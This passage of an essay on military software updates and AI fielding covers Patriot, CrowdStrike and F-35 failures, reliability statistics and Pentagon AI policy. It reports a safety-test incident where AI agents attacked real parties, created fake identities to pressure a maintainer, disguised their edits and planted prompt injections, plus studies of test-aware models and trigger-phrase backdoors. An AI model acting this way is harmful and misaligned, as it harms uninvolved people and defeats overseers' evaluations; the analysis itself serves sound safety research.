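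In the starting case of the retrofit model used earlier, fixing 20 faults in each of 84 missiles cost $168 million. If all 20 faults were instead in software, and each cost $2 million to correct and retest plus $100 per missile to install the fix, the total would be 20 × ($2,000,000 + 84 × $100), or about $40 million. Doubling the number of missiles would add only $168,000. The starting case also left out the engineering work, so the saving would be larger than these figures show.

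### The Pentagon's rules for continuous delivery

The best-known version of this argument in American defense policy comes from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board's report to Congress, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), called speed and cycle time the most important metrics for managing software. It argued that hardware can be developed, bought and maintained in sequence, while software needs improvement for as long as anyone uses it. It also argued that slow delivery is itself a danger, because troops go without tools they need. Dan Patt, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly complains that the Pentagon treats software as a frozen, finished product, and gives the F-35 as an example.

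The Pentagon adopted much of this thinking. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) requires a program to show that its software is usable in operations within a year of first committing development funds, then to deliver new capabilities at least once a year. For software embedded in a weapon, the annual updates start once the service has accepted the weapon. Until then, the program delivers its software to a realistic test environment.

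The rules still require testing but are meant to speed it up. Programs must combine and automate developmental and operational tests as far as practicable, and build in automatic monitoring of the software's performance. But oversight is lighter. A program on this pathway does not count as a major defense program, whatever it costs, and the data it reports to the Pentagon twice a year "will not be used for program oversight".

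The one-year deadline also limits the size of a first release. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, estimated from past projects that a military team could probably produce no more than about 28,000 lines of new code in a year, or the equivalent in adapted code. This limit is an advantage of the pathway, because faults are easier to trace in a small release.

To repair a fault in fielded software, someone must notice it, find its cause, correct it, retest the software, deliver the new version and install it. Software can be copied for free, which makes delivery and installation cheaper but doesn't help anyone notice a fault or check that the repair works.

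### Patriot: a correction that arrived too late

The US Army designed the Patriot air defense missile to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe. In the Gulf War of 1991 it had to stop Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew more than twice as fast. On 25 February the Patriot battery covering Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

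GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started, then converted the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits, which cannot represent one-tenth exactly. Each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had reached 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel nearly 700 meters. To confirm a target, the radar predicted where the target would appear next and ignored everything outside that area, so a large enough clock error made the radar look in the wrong place.

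The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours of continuous running, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the error grew in proportion to running time, the Army could have calculated the limit as 20 hours (8 × 50/20). It did not, because officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for as long as eight hours continuously, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

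| February 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11th | The Army's Patriot office receives the Israeli data |
| 16th | It releases corrected software |
| 21st | It warns users about "very long run times" without saying how long |
| 24th | The software reaches Saudi Arabia, according to Army papers |
| 25th | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26th | The software reaches Dhahran, according to GAO |

The Army papers come from The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). The two arrival dates are compatible if the software took two days to cross the country. The newspaper also reports that technicians sent no alert to the field, which conflicts with GAO's account of a message on the 21st. However, that message was not much better than no warning, because it gave no number of hours.

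Programmers produced the correction in five days, which was very fast by the standards of missile retrofits. Delivery took another eight to ten days because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport during a war. A secure data link could have cut delivery to hours, so on this point the case supports advocates of faster software updates.

The other steps are harder to speed up. American commanders had portable recorders that could have revealed the drift, but they chose not to connect them for fear of shutting the system down, so they depended on Israeli crews to notice the fault. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and installing each change put a battery out of action for one to two hours.

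Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The simplest repair was an instruction to restart every few hours, which the Army could have sent by radio as soon as it understood the Israeli data. Army investigators thought the software was the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know for certain. Even a correct clock would not have guaranteed a hit.

The Patriot's clock fault is not a clear example of concurrency. It mattered because the Army was using the weapon against new targets and for much longer periods than its designers had intended, so more testing against the original requirements might have missed it. A simple endurance test, like the one the Army ran after the war, would have found it.

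### CrowdStrike: copying the fault to every machine

A system that can send a correction to every machine at once can also spread a mistake that way. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed more than 8.5 million computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

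The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Several updates went out without trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input and the computer crashed.

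CrowdStrike had tested the feature with 12 automated cases, but all of them allowed any value for the 21st input, so they never reached the fault. An automatic checker then approved the July update because the checker had also been written for a program that supplied 21 inputs. The company had treated the update as data rather than code and had not run it on a test machine before release.

Engineers noticed the problem almost immediately and wrote a check for mismatched inputs the same day, but about 99% of the affected software was not back online until 29 July. CrowdStrike's program loads early in the startup process, and a computer that crashes as it starts cannot easily download a repair, so technicians had to fix many of the machines by hand. When repairs must be made this way, fixing a software fault costs about as much per unit as fixing a hardware fault.

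A bad software update to a weapon is the most extreme form of common fault, meaning a fault present in every copy. At the planned peak of Atlas production, a bad valve would have spread to 14 missiles a month, whereas a bad update could disable a whole force in an hour. If a service updated a weapon every week, and each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling every copy, the chance of at least one such failure over ten years (520 updates) would be 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41%.

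CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the July update had first gone to only 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release is probably the most valuable safeguard available to a military service that wants frequent updates.

Staging works only if the fault appears before the next group gets the update. A trial shorter than about 20 hours would have missed the Patriot's clock fault. Staging also leaves some units with a known fault for longer and keeps several versions in service at once, which made Atlas harder to maintain. In a war, a commander might reasonably skip the stages to get an urgent correction to everyone.

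### The F-35: software that needed new hardware

The argument for updates assumes that the hardware is finished, but in the F-35's current modernization it isn't. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the jet a new main computer, more memory and new cockpit displays, along with software to run them. Many of the new weapons, sensors and other improvements in a larger package called Block 4 depend on TR-3.

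The new computer's design was immature when Lockheed Martin began building jets around it. The program's head, Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, told Congress in April 2024 that the program was "using software to overcome hardware design maturity challenges" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Finished jets were going straight from the factory into storage because the services would not accept them without working software, and Schmidt blamed the delays on concurrency.

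In July 2024 the program began accepting new F-35s with a reduced version of the software, which lacked some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 jets that could not fight, according to a September 2025 GAO audit. The program was withholding about $5 million for each, or some $870 million. The services used the jets for training. Lockheed delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before.

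GAO found Block 4 over $6 billion above its original cost estimate and at least five years behind schedule. Its rounded figures, $10.6 billion and $16.5 billion, differ by $5.9 billion, and the higher one dates from 2021. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026, but it now expects to deliver a smaller set by 2031. Officials added capabilities along the way and GAO also blamed a weak business case, so overlap does not explain the whole overrun.

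The software itself provides a more direct test of the idea that updates are quick. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2025, compares the last three versions for jets with the older computer:

| Version | Attempts planned | Attempts needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
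| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | March 2023 | Not by September 2025 | No |

All three versions ran on the older, established computer, so immature hardware cannot fully explain these delays. It may have contributed indirectly, because the program had converted most of its development test aircraft to TR-3 and had few left for testing the older software.

During fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, a problem engineers call regression. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing. Each repair can therefore introduce faults that the next one must fix, which helps explain how three planned attempts became at least 13.

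Even noticing faults is difficult on the F-35. Pilots sometimes have to restart the jet's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance computer cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all, so the aircraft's reliability figures understate the problem.

Some of Block 4 is hardware, which a software update cannot install. By June 2026 the Marine Corps had accepted six F-35Bs with no radar, because the new APG-85 was not ready and the old radar does not fit the new one's mounting. Wolfe (2026), in *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*, reports that the Air Force plans to spend $133 million fitting the new radar to 14 of its jets, or $9.5 million each. Most of that is apparently for the radar itself, which costs nearly $9 million.

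The Marine Corps defended the overlap in a statement to TWZ's *It's Official*. It said officials had chosen a "highly concurrent" program, knowing the risk, so that new jets could take the Block 4 parts as soon as they arrived. Otherwise, it said, the factory would have kept building older jets that needed years of retrofits. The argument is serious, because overlap can prevent some retrofits as well as cause them. But the first production radars are not due until April 2028, so the services are giving up usable aircraft now to save depot time later, and each delay makes that trade look worse. A mounting that accepted either radar would have avoided most of the problem, but Lockheed has said that one could not be ready before a later production lot.

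### When a correction changes an AI model

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually point to the lines that changed. An AI model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. Retraining a model to correct one behavior can therefore affect others that seem unrelated.

Betley, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

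The researchers also trained a version of the model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave harmful answers only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen nothing wrong. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap because none of them created the condition that caused the crash. Because the experiment used deliberately bad training data and questions chosen to reveal the effect, it shows how far the effects of a narrow change can spread, but not how often ordinary retraining does such damage.

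The method of retraining also affects how much of a model's earlier ability survives. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks either by having them imitate example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The further retraining moved a model's answers from those it gave before, the more ability it lost. Developers could use that distance as a warning of regression, although it does not identify which ability has suffered.

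Updates can also introduce faults that reach the public, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

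Engineers can return software to an earlier version if that version works, an advantage the missile builders did not have. The Army had no Patriot software without the clock error until it wrote the correction, and new F-35s could not simply use the old software because it was written for a different computer.

### How many tests does a new version need?

The method used earlier for Schriever's five straight launches also gives an upper limit for a failure rate. If a system with failure rate *p* never fails in *n* independent trials, testers solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to

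*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score in 3,000 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. The formula also roughly reproduces the 29 straight successes that the Air Force would have needed to show that Atlas was 90% reliable (3/29 ≈ 10%). It is too crude for as few as five trials.

One failure raises the requirement. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 after a single failure, testers need about 4,700 trials in all.

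The trials must also resemble real use. CrowdStrike could have run its 12 test cases 3,000 times each without a crash, and 3,000 one-hour trials of a Patriot would have missed the clock error. In both examples, the formula would have indicated high reliability even though the trials left out the condition that caused the failure.

Repeating the full set of trials for every update takes much more testing when updates are frequent. If each trial takes ten minutes, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running on one test system, which fits easily into an annual update. Weekly updates would require 156,000 trials a year, enough to keep three test systems running day and night. That is feasible for software that runs in a simulator, but not for live missile launches or combat exercises.

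### What evidence survives an update

Test results apply to the version that testers used. If an update could change any part of a system's behavior, a strict tester has to set aside the earlier results and start testing again, as with the Atlas launches from before a design change. In practice, some of the earlier evidence can often still apply.

Earlier test results remain most useful when a change is isolated from everything else. If a missile gets a new warhead of the same weight and shape, the earlier flights are still evidence about the missile, and only the warhead's part of the reliability calculation needs new evidence. The same can be true of a software update that changes the map display, if the display cannot affect the weapon's other functions. But engineers have to show that the separation is real, because two programs that share a processor can interfere with each other by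 competing for time or memory, even if neither one's code refers to the other.

Retraining an AI model allows no such separation, because all its functions share the same weights. If developers instead leave the weights unchanged and add a separate filter to block certain outputs, more of the earlier test evidence still applies. They then mainly have to test whether the filter misses outputs it should block or blocks outputs users need.

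Testers can also compare the two versions directly. On any given task, the new version can fail only if the old one would have failed too or if the two respond differently. So

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement.

Suppose 6,000 trials without a failure have shown that the old version fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Testers then give both versions 6,000 fresh tasks drawn from real use and find no meaningful difference in their responses. The disagreement rate is also below about 1 in 2,000, so the new version fails less than once in 1,000 uses. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.)

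Comparing the old and new versions' responses doesn't reduce the number of trials, but it can make each trial much less work, because a computer can do the comparison without an expert judging whether each response is correct. Testers can also look for faults where the responses differ. The method is least useful for a large correction, since the new version is supposed to behave differently.

Testing new software against recorded data is also harder for a weapon that moves. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, its sensors detect different things from then on, and the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Testers need a realistic simulator, which needs updating as well. DOT&E expects the simulation model of the F-35 with 30R08 software to receive formal approval for operational testing early in fiscal year 2027, almost five years after that software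 version first flew.

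## Tests and field reports: military AI fielded before testing is complete

Defense Secretary Hegseth wants the military to use the newest commercial AI models within a month of their public release. He set that target in a 9 January memorandum to senior officials, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), where he wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger than fielding models with "imperfect alignment".

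Hegseth did not define alignment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, uses the term in its usual sense of whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. Unlike a faulty missile, which fails to do its job, an imperfectly aligned model may do its job by means that nobody authorized.

### The fielding order came before the test methods

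The January memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven lead projects had six months to produce a first demonstration with users. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models, so much of the policy concerns office work rather than weapons.

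Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for testing. In the earlier example of ten-minute software trials, a single failure raised the requirement to about 4,700 trials, which would take one test system 33 days. Using more test systems would solve this wherever a simulator is good enough, and a developer could hand over a model before its public release. Neither step would do much to shorten a field exercise with troops.

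The rules for weapons are stricter. They are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive revised in January 2023. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and some autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The directive also comes close to the principle of fly before you buy by requiring a weapon to have shown that it is reliable and effective "under realistic conditions", as Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* summarizes the text.

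The directive is department policy, so the waiver board could apparently set aside parts of it, although Hegseth's memorandum does not mention doing so. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to the policy database AGORA. A weapon could therefore be fielded before Congress is told of the waiver.

The directive's other weak point is its coverage. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis from July 2026, points out that nobody has settled whether this covers an AI agent that sifts intelligence and proposes a course of action. Such an agent does not fire weapons, but a bad recommendation from it could still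 get people killed.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also requires every AI system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as holding up under varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than most missile tests were designed to show. It calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and gives officials 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI.

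Those methods were due around October 2026, about nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day target. The services already had ways of testing AI, but the order to field it quickly came before a common standard for judging what they fielded.

The newest plan also starts from a deadline. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule that followed two months later. The project's leaders want to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous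 Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

The October date applies to a headquarters, which can open on time even if no drones are ready. But fixed dates like this one pushed most of the managers Foote interviewed into concurrency.

### What field reports can show so far

Few figures have been published on how often American military AI fails in service. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. He does not ask for a count of failures. The number of users is a poor substitute for that count, since people may use a tool heavily on their commander's orders, or before they find out where it goes wrong.

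Reports from recent wars mostly describe what a weapon did or could do. Just Security's examples include the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find and attack targets by itself when jamming cuts its radio link. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could continue toward a target after losing contact with their pilots. Just Security doesn't report how many drones flew off course or attacked the wrong target in either case.

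Even a weapon's degree of autonomy can be hard to establish. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces without an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. If investigators cannot agree on whether a person chose the target, they have little chance of calculating the reliability of the drone's targeting software.

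Anduril's Altius drones are an American example of caution. They can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly stated that it has deployed none. Holding back part of what a system can do is a form of limited fielding that the missile builders did not have, although they could put fewer Atlas missiles on alert.

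### A safety test that reached real people

The best numbers on unauthorized AI behavior come from a civilian test that went wrong. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. Its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the models' full ability, they gave the agents internet access and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off.

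In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

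Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The institute's staff had also misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks may make a model more likely to use forbidden methods, although some agents used them even with correct instructions.

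The rate therefore does not apply to a drone or to a soldier asking a chatbot for a summary. The incident is much better evidence that testers can overlook an entire kind of failure. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because it had not been clear with earlier models that they needed this instruction. The Minuteman safety group warned in 1961 that testers could overlook an entire kind of failure in launch circuits too.

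Monitoring was weak at first. The behavior began on 25 July, but staff did not discover it until the 28th, when a general security alarm picked up traffic passing through an anonymity network. They then stopped every run within about an hour, faster than any missile program could have withdrawn a faulty part. But the institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agent from succeeding.

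Anthropic reported a different set of four incidents, in which its models gained access to outside computer systems during tests. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, which undermined the whole group of tests regardless of which model was running.

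Anthropic's search for these cases also shows that investigators can review nearly everything an AI system has done, which they could not do with warheads, provided that somebody kept the records and they look in the right place. The company first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of records, and in August staff found a fourth incident, dating from January. They then scanned some 481 million records, examined 9.2 million in more detail, and found nothing else as serious. W47 inspectors could open only a sample of warheads and had no recording of how each one had behaved.

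### When a model states that it is being tested

After the incident, researchers at UK AISI rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers also found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

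Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same study, but they stated more often that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology site XenoSpectrum.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an older model takes 20% of its test runs for tests and a newer one takes 80%. Neither ever attacks when it takes the situation for a test, and both attack 25% of the time when they take it for real. The testers will record

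- older model: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- newer model: 0.20 × 25% = 5%.

The newer model looks four times safer in tests, although both models would attack equally often in real use. To distinguish this from a real improvement, testers need to know how each model behaves in the runs it treats as real. The newer model treats only a fifth of its runs as real, so it needs four times as many tests as the older one for the same margin of error.

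Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and then attacked them, so a belief that nothing was real may have raised its score for bad behavior. Testers therefore cannot correct every result by the same factor. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that decides on poor evidence during a test that its targets are simulated could do the same on a battlefield.

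Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI used this method on three earlier Anthropic models and found no case of them sabotaging safety research. But it pointed out that a more capable model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and the method might not catch that.

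An AI model might behave differently when it detects that it is in a military exercise, a problem missile testers did not face. Exercises contain many clues, such as a familiar range and an enemy that follows a script. If a model responds to these clues, testers could misjudge how it would perform in combat, even after a large and carefully sampled set of trials. Missile tests were unrealistic because people changed the physical conditions, by removing the warhead or moving the missile to California, but the missile could not detect that it was being tested.

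### One thousand units and one shared fault

The comparison between AI and the early missiles is an inference and does not appear in the Pentagon's AI policies. The sharpest difference between them concerns faults shared by every unit. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of failing on a given operation. The faults may be independent, such as a loose wire in one drone and a weak battery in another. Or all the drones may run the same model, with a fault that disables every one of them under conditions that occur on 1% of operations.

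| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no drone fails | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | effectively zero | 1% |

The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the average does not show the difference. If faults are independent, a commander can send a few extra drones and be confident of having enough, but extra drones do not help against the shared fault. With that fault, there is about a 39% chance that the whole force will fail at least once over 50 operations.

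A shared fault also makes tests look more informative than they are. If 300 drones all fly successfully on one afternoon, the 3/*n* rule gives a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, but only if the drones fail independently. For a fault that affects every copy at once, the afternoon is a single trial, and one success is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95% at the same confidence level. Testers would learn more by flying ten drones in each of 30 different settings, though even if every flight succeeded, the upper bound on the rate of shared failure would be about 10%.

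Real forces would have both kinds of fault, as the missiles did. All the W47 warheads had the same safety mechanism. Corrosion disabled them gradually, which gave inspectors time to notice, whereas software can fail in every copy at the same time.

Splitting the force between two models reduces the chance of losing all of it. Suppose 500 drones run each model, and the two models have separate faults that each occur on 1% of operations. The chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half roughly doubles, to 2%, and crews have two systems to maintain. The White House wants agencies to use several suppliers anyway, mainly so that no single company can cut them off.

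But models from different suppliers can have the same faults. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in other companies' models. The warhead designers had a similar problem when one misunderstanding about aging turned out to affect seven designs. Models trained in similar ways on similar data could likewise share a weakness that nobody notices until they fail together.

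### Daily use, cheap repairs and a thinking enemy

An AI office assistant gets far more use than any missile. The first Atlas squadron made eight launches in 13 months. If staff put a million questions a day to GenAI.mil, a serious fault that occurs once in a million questions would appear about once a day. Frequent use is the best argument that AI can be safe to field early, but that argument depends on people noticing and reporting what goes wrong. If staff reported only one in 50 of these errors, the first report would take about 50 days on average, and by then the Pentagon might have replaced the model.

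Many autonomous weapons will not get this kind of use. A service may store thousands of attack drones for a major war and fly only a few of them in exercises. Those drones are in much the same position as Polaris warheads, whatever technology they contain. Experience with the office assistant also provides little evidence of how the drones will perform, even if both use the same model, because answering a question about travel expenses does not test how the model identifies a tank.

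Copying a correction to every unit is cheap, which it was not for Minuteman, but each correction still needs testing for regressions. The Pentagon's plan is more unusual in how often it could replace whole models. A new model may remove an old fault whose cause no one had found, and may introduce different faults. The Air Force operated Minuteman for years, long enough to learn how it behaved, whereas a force that changes models every few months will always be using a fairly new one.

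One requirement in Hegseth's memorandum should help. Program managers must buy systems with open, modular interfaces, so that they can replace a component without the original contractor. If the AI model is a separate component, engineers can remove a bad one quickly and are more likely to be able to reuse earlier test results for the parts that did not change.

Conditions change faster for AI than they did for ballistic missiles, which mostly had fixed targets. Just Security describes a brigade launching a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks, using 20-minute-old reconnaissance. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt for individual tanks, and software that performed perfectly against an intact formation might select the wrong vehicles. Testers can add scattered tanks to the next trial only if they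 anticipate that situation.

An enemy can also look for faults. During the July incident, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out, a technique called prompt injection. An opponent could try the same against a military planning agent, or paint vehicles to confuse a drone's vision. A trick that works on one system will probably work on every other system running the same model. The failure rate may therefore not stay fixed, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary operations could occur every time after an enemy discovers it.

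### The case for fielding early

Supporters of faster fielding argue that the military has mostly been too slow to adopt AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has emphasized that it has historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The White House argues that rivals are already using AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and that earlier administrations slowed American troops down with bureaucracy.

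Delays in fielding a weapon can lead to deaths. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued guidance in the autumn of 2026 to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Suppose a base faces ten drone attacks a month. A system available now would stop half of them, while six more months of testing would produce one that stops 70%. Over those six months, the early system would stop 30 attacks. If its faults then took another six months to correct, it would let through 12 attacks that the fully tested system would have stopped, so fielding it early would still stop 18 more attacks over the year.

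This calculation assumes that the early system can do no harm. If it sometimes fires at friendly aircraft, one mistake could cancel much of the gain. The calculation also assumes that troops keep their other defenses. If troops move a base's guns elsewhere because they trust the new system, the base could end up worse off than before.

Early use produces some evidence that no test range can supply. Hegseth's memorandum relies on this when it calls for "continuous field experimentation" with feedback in days. The argument is strongest for small deployments, because the first hundred units show a service most of what the first thousand would. It also assumes that the service will act on what it learns. SAC, by contrast, ordered an eighth exercise at one silo at Walker Air Force Base after seven had failed there.

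The memorandum describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future". Planners said much the same about missiles in 1955, and the Soviet lead they feared never appeared. The White House has ordered intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI. Their findings could strengthen or weaken the case for haste, but only if the Pentagon reconsiders its deadlines when the findings arrive. The missile programs struggled to do that once the silos were half built. AI deployments should be easier to slow down, since an unused software license leaves no unfinished construction behind.

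### Missile-era practices that could carry over

Cold War planners assumed a reliability of 0.2 for each new type of missile and raised the figure later. Commanders could treat a newly fielded AI system the same way, by planning operations that succeed even if most of its copies fail. But if every new model started at 0.2 and was replaced within months, the figure would never rise, so planners would probably need rules for how much evidence from an old model counts toward its replacement. They would probably also need a separate estimate of the chance that all copies fail together, because sending more copies to make up for low reliability doesn't help if they all fail.

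Tests by ordinary service crews are at least as useful for AI as they were for Atlas. Specialists who evaluate a model know how to phrase a question and when to distrust the answer, but a tired soldier may not. Hegseth's plan to put AI in operators' hands could serve as a very large test of this kind if the services recorded errors as carefully as usage. The services could also run a model on live information without letting it act, and compare its recommendations with what people decided. Because the information is real, it would give the model fewer signs of a test to react to.

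A service can stage the deployment of AI by limiting the number of units, as the Air Force could have done by pausing after the first Atlas squadron. It can also limit what each unit may do without approval, as with the Altius drones, and relax the limit as evidence accumulates. Human approval is a safeguard only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code could examine it without time pressure, but an operator supervising a swarm might have only seconds.

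The missile programs also had to pay for large repair campaigns, such as Golden Ram and Red Heat. Hegseth's memorandum directs money toward faster deployment and more computing power but sets none aside for repairs. An AI repair fund would mostly pay staff to investigate reported errors, retest corrected models and keep an earlier version ready to restore. It would matter most for systems in storage, because their users don't encounter problems day to day and so don't report them.

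Contracts also affect how quickly an AI system can be fixed. The White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps test results valid, because the model in the field stays the one that testers examined. It could also delay an urgent fix, as transport delayed the Patriot software fix in 1991, unless the contract names an official who can approve one quickly.
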